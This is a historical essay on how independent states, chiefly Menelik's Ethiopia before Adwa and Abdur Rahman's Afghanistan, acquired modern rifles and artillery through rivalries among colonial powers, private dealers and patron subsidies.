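# How Independent States Bought Modern Arms from Rival Colonial Powers, 1870–1936

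## Rifles, sellers and independent states, 1870–1914

Between about 1870 and 1914, European powers took control of nearly all of Africa and much of southern and eastern Asia. In the same period, a few states that no European power governed equipped their armies with modern rifles, and some with cannon. The main examples are Ethiopia, Afghanistan, Siam (now Thailand) and Samori Touré's state in West Africa. Most of their modern weapons came from the conquering powers. Ethiopia's case continues until 1936, when Italy conquered it.

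One explanation is supplier rivalry, or competition between powers or firms that could supply arms, which meant that a buyer refused by one could turn to another. How much a ruler gained from such a purchase depended on the weapon, because European armies changed theirs several times in this period.

### The weapons

In 1850 the ordinary infantry weapon was still a muzzle-loader. The soldier poured powder down the barrel and rammed the bullet in after it, usually while standing. Storey's *Guns, Race, and Power in Colonial South Africa* describes how percussion caps, small metal caps that explode when struck, replaced the flint that had lit the powder, and how rifled barrels, whose spiral grooves spin the bullet and keep it straight, then replaced smooth ones. A smooth musket was of little use against a single man beyond about 100 yards. A rifled muzzle-loader of the 1850s could reach perhaps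 600, but it was no quicker to load.

A breechloader loads at the rear of the barrel, usually with a metal cartridge that holds bullet, powder and primer together, and fires one shot at a time. A soldier can load it lying down. Prussia had an early type, the Dreyse needle gun, from 1841. Britain decided to adopt breechloaders in 1864, a few months after Prussian troops had used the Dreyse with great success in Schleswig-Holstein, and France adopted the Chassepot in 1866.

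Heptinstall (2016), in *From Snider-Enfield, to Martini-Henry, to the Magazine Lee-Metford*, reconstructs the British rifle trials from the committees' papers. In February 1865 testers fired twenty shots from each rifle at a target 100 yards away. The muzzle-loading Enfield took 6 minutes 52 seconds, or about three shots a minute. The Snider, an Enfield with a hinged breech fitted to the old barrel, took 2 minutes 46 seconds, and only two minutes, or ten shots a minute, once it had sound cartridges. It misfired eight times in its first 270 rounds, but only once in 5,500 with better ammunition. One officer on the committee, Major Young, had argued that ordinary infantry should never carry breechloaders, because the men would be tempted to fire off all their ammunition.

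Britain adopted the Snider in 1866 and a purpose-built breechloader, the Martini-Henry, in 1874. The Martini-Henry's narrower bore, .45 inch against the Snider's .577, gave it a flatter and steadier shot. In trials at 1,000 yards, a wind that blew Snider bullets as much as fifty feet sideways moved bullets from the Henry rifle, whose barrel the Martini-Henry used, about twenty feet.

A repeater is a breechloader that feeds several cartridges from a magazine. Americans could buy one in 1860, but armies thought the early models too weak or too delicate for infantry. The Global Forensic and Justice Center's *Shoulder Arms* describes how the single-shot German Mauser of 1871 became a repeater in 1884 by gaining a tube of cartridges under the barrel, and looked nearly the same from outside. *'Thanks to God and Lieutenant General Sherman'*, a study of the United States Army's rifles, dates the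 spread of magazine rifles as standard issue in Europe from that year. Britain followed in December 1888 with the Lee-Metford. Magazines were mostly useful for short bursts of rapid fire. The British rifle had a metal plate to shut off the magazine, so that soldiers could load singly and keep the full magazine for a crisis.

Storz (2014), in *Rifles*, treats the French rifle of 1886, the first to use a propellant based on nitrocellulose, as a large advance. Black powder produced white smoke that hid the target and gave away the shooter's position, and the new "smokeless" powder avoided both problems. Rifles designed between 1886 and 1903 had bores of only 6.5 to 8 millimetres, and most held five cartridges. The first Lee-Metfords were magazine rifles but still used black powder, because the War Office thought the new propellants too risky.

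The Lee-Metford had sights marked to 2,800 yards, but a British tactical handbook of 1895 put the "decisive" zone inside 500 yards. At 2,800 yards the firer could not see a target, and a whole unit was meant to shower an area with bullets.

The Gatling machine gun, which the Royal Navy adopted in 1871, had ten barrels turned by a hand crank, according to Royal Museums Greenwich's *Gatling 10-Barrel*. Hiram Maxim's machine gun of 1884 used the force of each shot to load the next. Excell's *This week in 1884* gives its top rate of fire as 600 rounds a minute. The British Army ordered 120 Maxims in October 1888, and they took the same cartridge as the Martini-Henry rifle, according to the RGJ Museum.

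Field artillery changed last and most abruptly. A conventional gun rolled backwards when it fired, and the crew had to push it back and aim again. In the French 75-millimetre gun, which went into mass production in 1897–98, the barrel slid back more than a metre in a cradle while a brake of fluid and compressed air absorbed the shock and returned the barrel to its position, so the carriage stayed in place. Stevenson (2018), in *The field artillery revolution and the European military balance, 1890-1914*, reports that prototypes fired up to twenty-two rounds a minute, against one round every five minutes for the French gun of 1877. The 1877 figure looks low, since Russia's war minister claimed one round a minute for his own old guns, but even at that rate the prototypes were up to twenty-two times faster. By 1914 every major army had this "quick-firing" artillery.

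### The sellers

State arsenals such as Woolwich in Britain, Puteaux in France and Spandau in Prussia worked for their own armies and kept their best designs secret. France developed its 75 mm field gun with money from a secret fund. French police stopped British observers from examining the gun, and Stevenson thinks that France did not tell even Russia, its ally, how it worked. Armies did sell the rifles they had just replaced, which dealers bought cheaply and resold.

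Private arms makers had good reason to sell abroad. The largest were Armstrong and Vickers in Britain, Krupp in Germany and Schneider in France, with Remington and Winchester in the United States. In *Rulers, guns, and money*, Grant (2007) argues that these firms pursued their own profit, challenging the older picture of them as agents of their governments. In Grant's account, orders from their own states no longer kept them in business, so they had to find foreign ones, and they persuaded their governments that these sales brought prestige and influence.

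According to Stevenson's history of artillery, Krupp sold field guns to Belgium and supplied the model for a Russian howitzer, and Germany went to war with both countries in 1914. The Boer republics of southern Africa fought Britain in 1899–1902 with guns from Krupp and Schneider, and the Royal Artillery did so badly against them that Britain replaced its field guns altogether. By 1906, five French and German firms had quick-firing guns for export, two years before the German army finished re-equipping with its own.

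Governments still influenced the trade. During a diplomatic crisis in 1905–06, the German war minister advised the chancellor that to re-equip any faster, the government would have to persuade Krupp and its competitor Ehrhardt to suspend their export orders. He thought this would be so conspicuous that it might provoke a war. Credit mattered as well. Serbia had always bought its guns from Austria-Hungary, but after a change of dynasty in 1903 it turned to Schneider, with the help of a loan from French and German banks. A rival supplier and foreign credit allowed a small state to stop buying its guns from a powerful neighbour.

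Few African or Asian rulers could order from a factory in this way. Many dealt with merchants in colonial ports, who bought wholesale in Europe and sold to anyone with money or goods. These ports included Freetown in British Sierra Leone, Djibouti on the French Somali coast and Muscat at the mouth of the Persian Gulf. Colonial governments often banned or licensed the trade, with mixed results. The Dutch company that founded the Cape Colony banned frontier settlers from selling guns to Africans, and Britain kept the rules in force after 1795, but Storey calls them "ineffectual". In the nineteenth century merchants and missionaries there encouraged Africans to buy firearms for their own security, and second-hand muzzle-loaders flooded the market at low prices.

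This evidence fits poorly with the common view that Europeans took great care to keep the new weapons from Africans and Asians. *Imperialism and War Technology*, a summary of a 1979 article by the historian Daniel Headrick, takes that view. Some governments did try, but to deny a ruler rifles, a government had to restrain its own manufacturers and port merchants and hope that rival governments restrained theirs.

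### The states

Menelik II ruled Shewa, a kingdom in the Ethiopian highlands, from 1865, and all Ethiopia as emperor from 1889 to 1913. His army defeated the Italians at Adwa in March 1896. Ethiopia stayed independent until Italy invaded again in 1935 and took the capital, Addis Ababa, in May 1936.

Abdur Rahman Khan became emir of Afghanistan in 1880, when a British army in Kabul needed a ruler it could leave in charge of the country. He reigned until his death in 1901, took British money and weapons, and let Britain control his foreign relations. Afghanistan regained that control in 1919 after a short war.

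Chulalongkorn, king of Siam from 1868 to 1910, ruled a country between British Burma and Malaya on one side and French Indochina on the other. Siam ceded the lands east of the Mekong to France in 1893, more territory to France in 1904 and 1907, and four Malay states to Britain in 1909, but no colonial power ever governed the rest of the country.

From the 1860s onwards, Samori Touré built a state in the uplands of what are now Guinea, Mali and Ivory Coast. His forces fought the French, with truces, from 1882 until French troops captured him in 1898. He died in exile in Gabon in 1900.

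Suppliers had a different relationship with buyers in Madagascar, Basutoland and the Persian Gulf. Queen Ranavalona III reigned over most of Madagascar from 1883, though her prime minister, Rainilaiarivony, held the real power. A French expedition took the capital in 1895, and France annexed the island the next year.

Basutoland, now Lesotho, was the mountain kingdom of Moshoeshoe I, who accepted British rule in 1868 as protection against Boer settlers. The Cape Colony took over its government in 1871 and tried to disarm its people in 1880. They fought back in the Gun War, and Britain resumed direct rule in 1884.

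In the Persian Gulf, merchants at Muscat, which the sultan of Oman ruled, sold rifles that were carried through Persia to Afghanistan and to the tribes on India's north-west frontier. The British navy tried to stop this trade in the years before 1914.

### The rivalries

Britain and France competed over the widest area. In West Africa their colonies lay side by side, so a ruler at war with one might trade with the other. They were rivals in Madagascar and on either side of Siam, and they came close to war in 1898 at Fashoda on the upper Nile. In 1904 they settled most of their colonial quarrels in the Entente Cordiale.

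Britain and Russia were rivals in Central Asia. Russian armies took Tashkent in 1865 and Merv in 1884, and their advance to the edge of Afghanistan made British governments fear for India. A clash between Russian and Afghan troops at Panjdeh in 1885 nearly led to war between Britain and Russia. In 1907 the two empires signed a convention that divided Persia into spheres of influence and left Afghanistan within Britain's sphere.

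Italy and France fell out over Tunisia, which Italy had hoped to gain and France occupied in 1881. The following year Italy joined Germany and Austria-Hungary in the Triple Alliance. Italian Massawa on the Red Sea and French Djibouti on the Gulf of Aden were both outlets for Ethiopia's trade, and France had little wish to see Italy control Ethiopia, which lay inland of its own small colony. Relations between France and Italy improved from about 1900.

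All three rivalries had cooled by 1907, and a rivalry could end without the consent of a ruler who relied on it.

### Obtaining arms and staying independent

Rulers bought guns while the colonial powers quarrelled, and their states survived, but this sequence alone does not show that the guns saved them. Grant does link arms sales to resistance, noting that Ethiopia had bought weapons from Italy before Italy tried to conquer it. The link also makes military sense. Headrick argues that the new rifles favoured the defender, that African and Asian armies often lost because they attacked, and that groups which did get European weapons were "remarkably hard to put down", if only for a time.

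Modern rifles did not guarantee a state's survival. Samori had breechloaders and repeaters but still lost his state. In a 1966 article that Storey discusses, the historian Martin Legassick attributed even Samori's long success largely to new military formations and support for local gunsmiths, neither of which came from foreign sellers. Weapons could also provoke the attack they were meant to prevent. In southern Africa, settlers saw armed Africans as a threat to order, and their alarm helped produce the Cape's disarmament law of 1878.

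Siam is a harder case because a state between two rival powers may find sellers because of the rivalry and also survive because neither rival will let the other take it. Arms purchases and independence would then occur together even if the arms did nothing to preserve independence. Independence also came in degrees. A ruler could keep his throne and army while losing territory or, as in Afghanistan, the right to deal with other governments.

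In each case, we therefore need to ask separately whether rivalry among strong states let a weaker one obtain arms, and whether those arms kept it independent.

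## Competing suppliers as leverage: Ethiopia before Adwa

A buyer has leverage when it can get better terms because it could credibly turn to another supplier. A ruler who can buy rifles only at a merchant's price and on the merchant's conditions has access to a market but no leverage. He has leverage only if a seller who refuses him, or asks too much, has reason to expect that somebody else will take the order. For an inland ruler, better terms could mean a lower price, more rifles, permission to bring them through a port, or fewer political conditions.

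Showing that a ruler had leverage therefore requires some evidence that one supplier made concessions because of competition from another, not just a count of the countries that sold to him.

Menelik II is the usual example of a ruler who used competing suppliers as leverage. According to African Arguments' *The Untold Story of the Battle of Adowa*, he played French merchants against Italian diplomats and used Italian arms to deter Italy. This is hard to check from the Ethiopian side because most official Ethiopian documents of the 1890s were lost in the war of 1936, according to Richard Seltzer's introduction to his translation of *From Entotto to the River Baro*, an account of the country by the Russian officer Bulatovich. Much of the remaining evidence comes from Italian, French and British officials, who watched one another's sales closely and had reasons to exaggerate them.

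### Arms for the king of Shewa

From 1878 until 1889, Menelik was a vassal of Emperor Yohannes IV, who ruled from the north, but he kept his own foreign policy. *Colonial Powers and Ethiopian Frontiers 1880–1884* (Rubenson, Aklilu and colleagues, 2021) collects the surviving official letters from those years. All of Menelik's letters to European governments went to Italy or France, most of them to Italian consuls and agents, and they dealt mainly with trade and explorers. Italy and France were then competing for footholds on the coast nearest to Shewa. Italy held Assab and, from 1885, Massawa, while France held Obock and later Djibouti. Britain held Aden, across the water, and Zeyla on the Somali coast.

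Every route inland crossed the country of the Afar, whose strongest ruler, Mahammad Hanfadhē of Awsa, welcomed trade but would not give up land. The crossing was dangerous. Egypt is said to have sent Menelik rifles in September 1875, but Darkwah (1966), in *The Rise of the Kingdom of Shoa*, doubts that they arrived. Menelik's envoy was travelling home with an Egyptian military expedition when Afar fighters killed him and nearly everyone else in it.

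Darkwah traced the later imports shipment by shipment through European archives. Italians began supplying arms with a geographical expedition that reached Shewa in 1876, and over the next few years they brought 447 firearms, including cannon. Then Pietro Antonelli, an Italian count, privately contracted to sell Menelik 2,000 Remingtons, single-shot breechloaders of American design. By the time he delivered them in late 1882, he had become his government's envoy. Antonelli apparently signed a second private contract for 50,000 more, but Darkwah could not establish how many of these arrived.

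French arms came through private traders. Jules Brémond landed 6,000 rifles at Obock in March 1883, after Menelik had advanced him about 80,000 francs for them. Paul Soleillet sold 200 breechloaders and 2,000 muskets on his first journey. Arthur Rimbaud set out with 800 rifles in 1886. The shipments that Darkwah lists add up to roughly 7,500 firearms from Italy and about 20,000 from private traders, most of whom were French.

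Menelik paid mostly in ivory and other local products. One caravan that left for Assab around the end of 1885 carried 966 tusks as part payment of his debts to Antonelli and others. Italian officials often called their rifles "gifts" to get around British efforts to ban the arms trade, but Darkwah shows that Menelik paid for nearly all of them. Buyers sometimes paid for guns they never received. A trader named Pino took 6,000 thalers (the Austrian silver coin that circulated in the region) from Ras Gobana, Menelik's leading general, and could neither deliver the guns nor return the money, so Gobana kept him in his army until he worked off the debt.

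The ivory and silver came largely from conquest. Darkwah puts the tribute of Menelik's dependent territories at no less than 200,000 thalers a year, and most of these territories belonged to the Oromo, whom European writers then called Galla. Menelik used rifles to take Oromo land and used the wealth from that land to buy more rifles. The Arsi Oromo, who could field more men than the Shewans, repelled four campaigns in the early 1880s. A fifth defeated them in 1886, with more than 6,000 Arsi killed in a single battle. Darkwah attributes their defeat to the invaders' better weapons. Menelik controlled the movement of guns so strictly that European travellers needed his permission to carry their own.

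### What the suppliers wanted

The French traders wanted a profit, while Italy wanted an ally against Yohannes, whose general Ras Alula had destroyed an Italian column at Dogali, inland from Massawa, in January 1887. Later that year Italy signed a convention with Menelik which, according to World History Encyclopedia's *Italo-Ethiopian Wars*, guaranteed him weapons in return for his neutrality. Italy promised him 5,000 rifles.

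By 1888 the Italian government wanted Menelik to attack Yohannes, but he had not done so. When Vincenzo Ragazzi, Menelik's Italian go-between, asked for 80,000 cartridges for him, the war ministry refused because it thought it wiser to wait and see what he intended. Ragazzi set out in September with 62 Remingtons and 6,000 cartridges. Another thousand rifles, packed in February and waiting at Naples, seem never to have left.

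Menelik had French suppliers at the time, but they did not prevent this refusal. Italy soon reversed itself, and in January 1889 Antonelli arrived with 4,700 Remingtons and 220,000 cartridges. Darkwah attributes the reversal to the death of Yohannes's son and heir in about July 1888, which made Menelik the likely next emperor. Italian officials did monitor their competitors, and in February 1889 the foreign ministry had its consul in Marseille confirm that Brémond had shipped 2,500 Remingtons. But Antonelli's rifles had already reached Menelik by then, so that report cannot explain their delivery. In this episode Menelik's bargaining power came mostly from his ability to help or harm Italy, and only perhaps from the existence of other sellers.

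The evidence is clearer on ports. French traders usually moved their cargo between ships at Aden, which required a British licence. In February 1886 the British authorities there refused to let Soleillet tranship 2,100 rifles and 300,000 cartridges, but eventually agreed after the French vice-consul kept pressing them. Britain and France made agreements on the arms trade in 1884 and November 1886, but both were aimed at the Somali and Afar peoples near the coast and did not cover Yohannes or Menelik. In 1888 Britain protested that France was granting licences too freely. The French foreign minister, Flourens, agreed that Europeans should keep modern weapons from the small chiefs of the coast. But he said Yohannes and Menelik were powerful independent princes who would buy from Italy or another supplier if they could not buy through French or British territory.

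France had its own reasons for wanting the trade to continue, so Flourens's argument was convenient. It was also hard to rebut because Italy was selling arms. Talks about a stricter agreement began, but traders kept shipping rifles during them.

### The Treaty of Wuchale

Yohannes died in March 1889 fighting the Mahdists of Sudan, and Menelik claimed the throne. On 2 May he signed the Treaty of Wuchale with Antonelli, conceding a border that put Asmara and part of the northern highlands on the Italian side. In return, Article 6 opened Massawa to arms for Ethiopia, but only for the emperor himself. He had to send the Italian authorities a request under his seal for each shipment, and Italian soldiers would escort the caravan to the frontier. This exclusive right was useful to a new emperor with armed rivals, but Italy would know of every shipment on that road and could hold any of them back.

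In October, Menelik's cousin Makonnen, the governor of Harar, signed an additional convention in Rome. According to *Treaty of Wichale / Uccialli*, Menelik could borrow four million lire, but Italy would collect the customs of Harar if he failed to pay the interest. Harar lay on the road to Djibouti and Zeyla, so a default would have given Italy some control over the other routes as well.

The quarrel was over Article 17. In the Italian text, the emperor consents to make use ("consente di servirsi") of the Italian government in all his dealings with other powers, while in the Amharic text he could use it if he wished. Article 19 declared both texts official and in perfect agreement, so the treaty gave no way to choose between them. Italy read its version as an obligation and announced a protectorate over Ethiopia. According to the South African Military History Society, most European powers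 recognised the protectorate, but France, Russia and Turkey did not.

Under the Italian reading, Menelik could have dealt with France or Russia only through Rome, so he could not have used French or Russian rifles as leverage against Italy. He rejected the protectorate and, in 1893, denounced the treaty.

In October 1891 Makonnen's agent asked for permission to bring 100 Winchester rifles, an American repeater, and 20,000 cartridges through Zeyla. The correspondence is in the Qatar Digital Library's *File 869/1904 Pt 1 'Arms Traffic'*. Colonel Stace, the British agent for the Somali coast, forwarded the request, writing, "I strongly recommend permission as he gets freely through Jibuti". He added that he had just received strong evidence that Makonnen wanted a friendly understanding with Britain. Sir Evelyn Baring, the British consul-general in Egypt, telegraphed this to London on 31 October.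 Lord Salisbury, the prime minister and foreign secretary, agreed by 4 November, and the India Office had telegraphed its approval to Aden by the next day.

This was leverage in the strict sense, because a British official recommended dropping a restriction and gave the rival port as one of his reasons. The order was tiny and he also had another reason, so the letters are not enough to tell how Britain would have answered a request for ten thousand rifles. Still, Britain dealt directly with Menelik's governor over a supply of repeaters, even though it was one of the powers that had accepted Italy's claim to speak for Ethiopia. That same month the India Office also proposed making representations to the French government.

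Italian supply ended when relations broke down. Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, reports that Menelik then tried to increase his other imports, with Makonnen in a central role. In 1895 rifles and artillery came from Russia and France through Djibouti, according to the South African Military History Society. Forgotten Weapons' *The Gras in Ethiopia* reports that Russia sent many of its Berdan rifles to help a fellow Orthodox country, while France supplied its Gras rifles and carbines to check Italy. A French officer named Carrère also taught Menelik's gunners to use their Hotchkiss guns before Adwa, according to TWL Ethiopia's *From Yohannes to Menilek*.

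Menelik could not have replaced these suppliers with workshops of his own. TWL Ethiopia also describes how he once ordered his Swiss engineer, Alfred Ilg, to build a rifle. Ilg warned him that it would cost far more than an imported one and be much worse. Menelik insisted because he wanted to know whether a rifle could be made in the country at all. He kept it in a place of honour in his armoury but continued to import arms.

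### The rifles at Adwa

On 1 March 1896 Menelik's army met an Italian force of 17,700 men, many of them African soldiers in Italian service. *Battle of Adwa* (2018) collects the most often repeated figures for Menelik's army: 80,000 men with rifles, 20,000 with spears and swords, and 42 pieces of artillery. The Italians had 56. Four other estimates concern how many rifles the Ethiopians had and where they came from. One is an official Italian estimate dated 8 February 1896, three weeks before the battle, which Caulk found in the colonial archives and reported in *Firearms and Princely Power in Ethiopia in the Nineteenth Century* (1972).

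| Source | Date | Estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| African Arguments | 1887 | about 25,000 modern rifles | Menelik's imports |
| Darkwah | 1889 | 21,726 rifles, 11,692 other guns, 6 cannon | known shipments to Menelik, mostly counted at the coast |
| Italian officials, in Caulk | February 1896 | over 14,000 muzzle-loaders, as many Remingtons, 5,800 Vetterlis | arms that Italy helped Menelik to acquire |
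| *Battle of Adwa* | March 1896 | 80,000 men with rifles, 42 guns | Menelik's army at the battle |
| Weapons and Warfare | 1896 | perhaps 100,000 breechloaders | Menelik's forces |

The known shipments Darkwah lists come to about 33,400 small arms other than pistols, less than half of what 80,000 riflemen would need. Darkwah warns that this total is only part of what Menelik had. Much of the gap must come from the years after 1889, when the French trade was large and, as Caulk says, its extent "remains obscure". Menelik also did not buy all of the guns himself. In the late 1880s Yohannes and Menelik each had several tens of thousands of firearms, and the northern lords who had served Yohannes fought on Menelik's side at Adwa.

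The last two figures also conflict. If Menelik had 100,000 breechloaders, it is odd that a fifth of his men at Adwa carried spears, although garrisons elsewhere may have held the rest of the guns. So high a number of breechloaders is also odd because about two-fifths of the weapons Italy had supplied were muzzle-loaders. The safest statement is that Menelik had tens of thousands of breechloaders, mostly single-shot and of several makes, and that the Italians faced several times as many rifles as they had.

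The Italian count rests on what Caulk calls very incomplete records. If every Remington and Vetterli on the list was still in use in 1896, Italy had supplied roughly 20,000 breechloaders, between a fifth and a quarter of the number that the two larger estimates suggest. So most of the rifles used against the Italians at Adwa had probably not come from Italy.

### Did rivalry arm Ethiopia?

The argument that it did has five steps.

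1. Menelik could reach several suppliers, by routes that no single power controlled.
2. These powers wanted different things from Ethiopia, so they did not close the coast together.
3. Each knew that its refusal would send the trade to a rival, and loosened its own restrictions for that reason.
4. Ethiopia therefore got many more rifles than a single supplier, or a united group of them, would have let it have.
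5. Those rifles made a difference at Adwa.

The first step holds, although less firmly for the 1880s than for the 1890s. Much of the French trade passed through Aden under British licence, so Britain might have slowed the trade if it had been willing to offend France. The second step holds until 1896, and a joint agreement on arms for Ethiopia came only in 1906. Flourens's reply of 1888 and the Zeyla letters of 1891 directly support the third step. But it fits Italy poorly, since Italy refused cartridges in 1888 while French traders were selling, and later stopped supplying altogether.

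Rivalry between European states seems to have helped Menelik most by keeping his route to the sea open, while merchants did much of the other work of supplying him. Europe was full of discarded rifles, and a sceptic can argue that merchants would have found a way to sell them whatever governments did, so rivalry added little. But a merchant in Marseille still had to land his cases somewhere, and governments controlled the ports. The years after Menelik's break with Italy are the nearest thing to a test. He had lost a supplier that had sent him thousands of rifles and was on the way to war with it, but he could still import rifles and artillery in 1895 because Djibouti belonged to France, which did not want Italy to win.

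The fifth step is harder to judge from numbers. Menelik's army was more than five times the size of the Italian one, so it might have won with fewer rifles. The Arsi war suggests it would not have, since the Arsi also outnumbered their enemy and eventually lost to firearms.

### Profit, policy and Italy's mistake

Grant offers a rival explanation, that arms firms put profit before their governments' wishes. If he is right, the powers' quarrels matter less, because private sellers would undermine any policy. He adds that industrial and banking interests often worked against diplomacy. His chapter "Arms trade colonialism" deals with Ethiopia and Djibouti.

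The French traders partly fit this pattern. Brémond and Soleillet sold to whoever paid, and their cargoes embarrassed the French government, which had just signed agreements with Britain. Yet a French vice-consul argued for Soleillet's licence, and the foreign minister defended the whole trade. Traders who sold rifles to Menelik served French policy whether or not they cared about it. In the 1880s Menelik mostly bought rifles, and he bought them from travelling merchants with a few thousand at a time rather than from large manufacturers. These merchants were even more independent of their governments than Krupp was, but they depended more on a friendly port.

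Italy fits the thesis worst. Antonelli's first contracts were private business, but after that the Italian government decided what to send, supplying rifles as a reward and withholding them as a punishment. Government policy, much more than uncontrolled commerce, armed Italy's future enemy. Negash (2025), in *Italian strategies of colonialism in Ethiopia, 1887 to 1896*, calls this the "politica scioana", or Shewan policy, and distinguishes it from the later "politica tigrina", under which Italy turned to the lords of Tigray in the north. Britain had encouraged Italy to establish itself on this coast as a counterweight to France.

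Italy's Shewan policy made some sense on its own terms. It secured Menelik's neutrality in 1887 and a treaty with a large cession of land in 1889. But Menelik's friendship ended within a few years, when the Remingtons he had received for it still worked.

The conditions Italy set also show a limit to Menelik's leverage. Rival rulers within Ethiopia competed for suppliers, so Italy could favour Menelik over Yohannes, and later try to use Tigray against Menelik.

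### The emperor and the regional lords

Caulk studies this second competition. He argues that by the last quarter of the century nobody could contend for the throne without firearms, chiefly breechloaders, though these weapons did not make the throne secure. Neither Yohannes nor Menelik built a European-style army that answered only to the centre, and by the turn of the century rifles, and even machine guns, had spread widely enough among regional lords to reinforce the old division of power.

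Darkwah reached a different conclusion about Shewa before 1889. There the best weapons went to the royal bodyguard, and soldiers whom a governor had armed returned their guns after each campaign. Governors owed their posts to the king and could lose everything at his word. Imported rifles therefore strengthened the king. The two findings are compatible, because Menelik's governors in Shewa owed their power to him and the great lords of the north did not. Darkwah thinks that Menelik gradually extended the Shewan system to the whole empire. Caulk doubts that Menelik had succeeded even by the early twentieth century.

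Menelik had been the most successful of the armed regional lords. Article 6 of the Treaty of Wuchale reserved the arms trade through Massawa for the emperor, which would have made it harder for anyone to repeat what he had done to Yohannes. He lost that monopoly when the treaty collapsed. A French officer reported in 1906 that the emperor forbade the sale of firearms to Tigrayans and Oromo, but that the Oromo got them anyway by joining his campaigns for plunder.

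At Adwa this dispersal helped Menelik, because the lords came to him with their men. Ras Sibhat of Agame, who had been co-operating with the Italians, crossed to the emperor's camp on the night of 12 February 1896, less than three weeks before the battle. But in 1909 the governor of southern Tigray raised more than 9,000 men with rifles and machine guns to keep out a general from Shewa, and the government's troops won only after the rebels had turned to looting and used up most of their ammunition.

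## One patron arming a buffer state: Afghanistan under Abdur Rahman Khan

Menelik paid for nearly all of his rifles and could order them from more than one country. Abdur Rahman Khan, the emir of Afghanistan, dealt only with Britain, which paid him a yearly subsidy and occasionally sent him arms. Britain was his patron, meaning a power that gives or subsidises arms for its own strategic ends instead of selling them for profit.

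A ruler armed by a single patron does not have to pay in ivory or silver. But the patron decides how much to give and when to stop, and if it refuses, the ruler has no competing supplier to turn to. He has to rely on the patron's fear of what would happen without him.

In 1878 the emir Sher Ali received a Russian mission in Kabul and turned back a British one. Britain, fearing Russian influence in Afghanistan, invaded. By 1880 it wanted to leave without letting Russia in. Afghanistan became a buffer state, an independent state between two rival powers, each of which would rather see it independent than controlled by the other.

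### The rival that did not sell

Abdur Rahman, Sher Ali's nephew, knew the Russians well. After losing a civil war to his uncle, he had lived in Samarkand for about ten years on a Russian pension. He seemed well placed to play Russia and Britain against each other.

Wheeler's 1895 biography, *The Ameer Abdur Rahman*, shows why the emir could not turn to Russia for arms. In 1873 Russia had agreed that Afghanistan lay outside its sphere of influence. In October 1880 the Russian ambassador told London that his government had forbidden General Kaufmann, the governor of Russian Turkestan, to send the emir even a letter of compliments. Three years later the Russian foreign minister said that the ban extended to letters recommending travellers. The 1873 understanding did not mention rifles, but it worked as a supplier agreement, a bargain between possible suppliers that removes the buyer's alternatives.

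Rivalry with Russia therefore gave Britain a reason to arm the emir but did not give him a second supplier. He accepted this in public. In a state paper of June 1886, he called Sher Ali a fool for seeking Russian help against the British, because if it had worked, nobody would have been left to help him remove the Russians. The emir probably expected British officials to read the paper, but the reasoning was sound for a ruler with an empire on each side.

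### Money and arms

Britain was in a weak position when it made its first payments. On 27 July 1880 Ayub Khan, who held Herat and was a son of Sher Ali, defeated a British force at Maiwand, near Kandahar. Three days later the British political officer, Sir Lepel Griffin, met Abdur Rahman near Kabul and told him what Britain might give him for his immediate needs.

Abdur Rahman replied with a story about a man who took a roll of cloth to a tailor for one suit and let the tailor talk him into five, all of which came out too small even for a child. He compared himself to that man because he agreed to all the British proposals but questioned whether he would have the means to carry them out. He got 665,000 rupees before the army left in August, and the promise of 500,000 more in September.

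The best evidence for the totals is ministers' statements to Parliament, recorded in Hansard. Lord Hartington, the Secretary of State for India, said in June 1881 that Britain had paid the emir just over 39½ lakhs, or nearly £390,000, as a gift. Of this, 9½ lakhs was money that British troops had found in the Kabul treasury in 1879, so almost a quarter of the gift had already belonged to the Afghan state. In April he had told the Commons that India had given the emir ammunition because the British occupation had left his arsenal almost empty.

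| Date | Money | Arms | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1880–81 | just over 39½ lakhs in all | 30 guns, and two grants of small-arms ammunition | Hansard, Wheeler |
| 1883 | 12 lakhs a year | none with the subsidy | Hansard |
| 1885 | no change | a promise of arms and ammunition if war broke out with Russia | Wheeler |
| Early 1890s | no change | Hotchkiss guns that the emir had ordered, stopped at Karachi | Wheeler |
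| 1893 | 18 lakhs a year | freedom to import, and some arms as a gift | Qatar Digital Library |

The yearly subsidy began as Russia advanced. In October 1882 some of the Turkmen of Merv, north of the Afghan border, signed a convention with a Russian governor, and a Russian officer visited the town disguised as a trader. In February 1883 the viceroy of India, Lord Ripon, wrote to reassure the emir, and in June he offered him 12 lakhs a year, payable monthly, for his troops and the defence of his north-western frontier.

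Most of this patronage paid for soldiers. Wheeler gives an infantryman's pay as five Kabuli rupees a month, plus some grain. At that rate, the 30,890 regular infantry reported in 1882 would have cost about 18½ lakh Kabuli rupees a year. The subsidy was in Indian rupees, which were worth more, so it could have covered at least two-thirds of that cost, although the emir often paid his men months late.

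How many rifles Britain sent is much less certain. Wheeler found no trustworthy published figure, and his description of the army in 1882 suggests that the supply had been modest. The army's 58,740 men had 182 artillery pieces. The regular infantry's rifles ranged from Martini-Henrys to the Brunswick, an obsolete muzzle-loader. India had given Sher Ali 1,200 Brunswicks in 1870. Many of the militia still had matchlocks, which they fired with a burning cord.

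### What Britain wanted in return

Britain set its main condition before the subsidy began. In the letter that Griffin handed over in the summer of 1880, it recognised Abdur Rahman as emir and told him that he could have "no political relations with any foreign power except with the British Government". If a foreign power attacked him without provocation, Britain would help as much as it thought necessary, provided he followed its advice on foreign affairs "unreservedly". Britain promised not to interfere in his internal government or station an English resident in his country.

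In August 1883 Joseph Cowen, a member of Parliament, asked whether the new subsidy gave Britain control of Afghan foreign policy, as earlier subsidies had. According to Hansard, the minister replied that Britain had imposed no such condition. This was true of the subsidy, but it was misleading because Britain had set that condition three years earlier.

Britain's second hold on the emir was its control over the transit of arms through India. Afghanistan has no coast, so goods from Europe came through India unless they crossed Russian territory or Persia. The Government of India could therefore stop weapons that the emir had bought with his own money. Merchants later ran rifles from Muscat through Persia, many of them to the frontier tribes.

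British India blocked arms bound for the emir in the early 1890s, after several quarrels. The emir's troops had advanced to Asmar, on the edge of the tribal country that India wanted to control. His officials had honoured deserters from an Indian regiment and raided a district in Baluchistan. He resented the railway tunnel that India had built towards Kandahar, which he compared to a knife in his vitals. When Hotchkiss guns that his agents had ordered in England reached Karachi, the British authorities told him they would not let war material cross their territory. Wheeler, who generally approved of British policy, called this a legitimate reprisal.

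In 1891 the rival port of Djibouti helped Makonnen get British permission for his Winchesters. Abdur Rahman had no such alternative port, so his patron could refuse him with little risk of losing the trade to anyone else.

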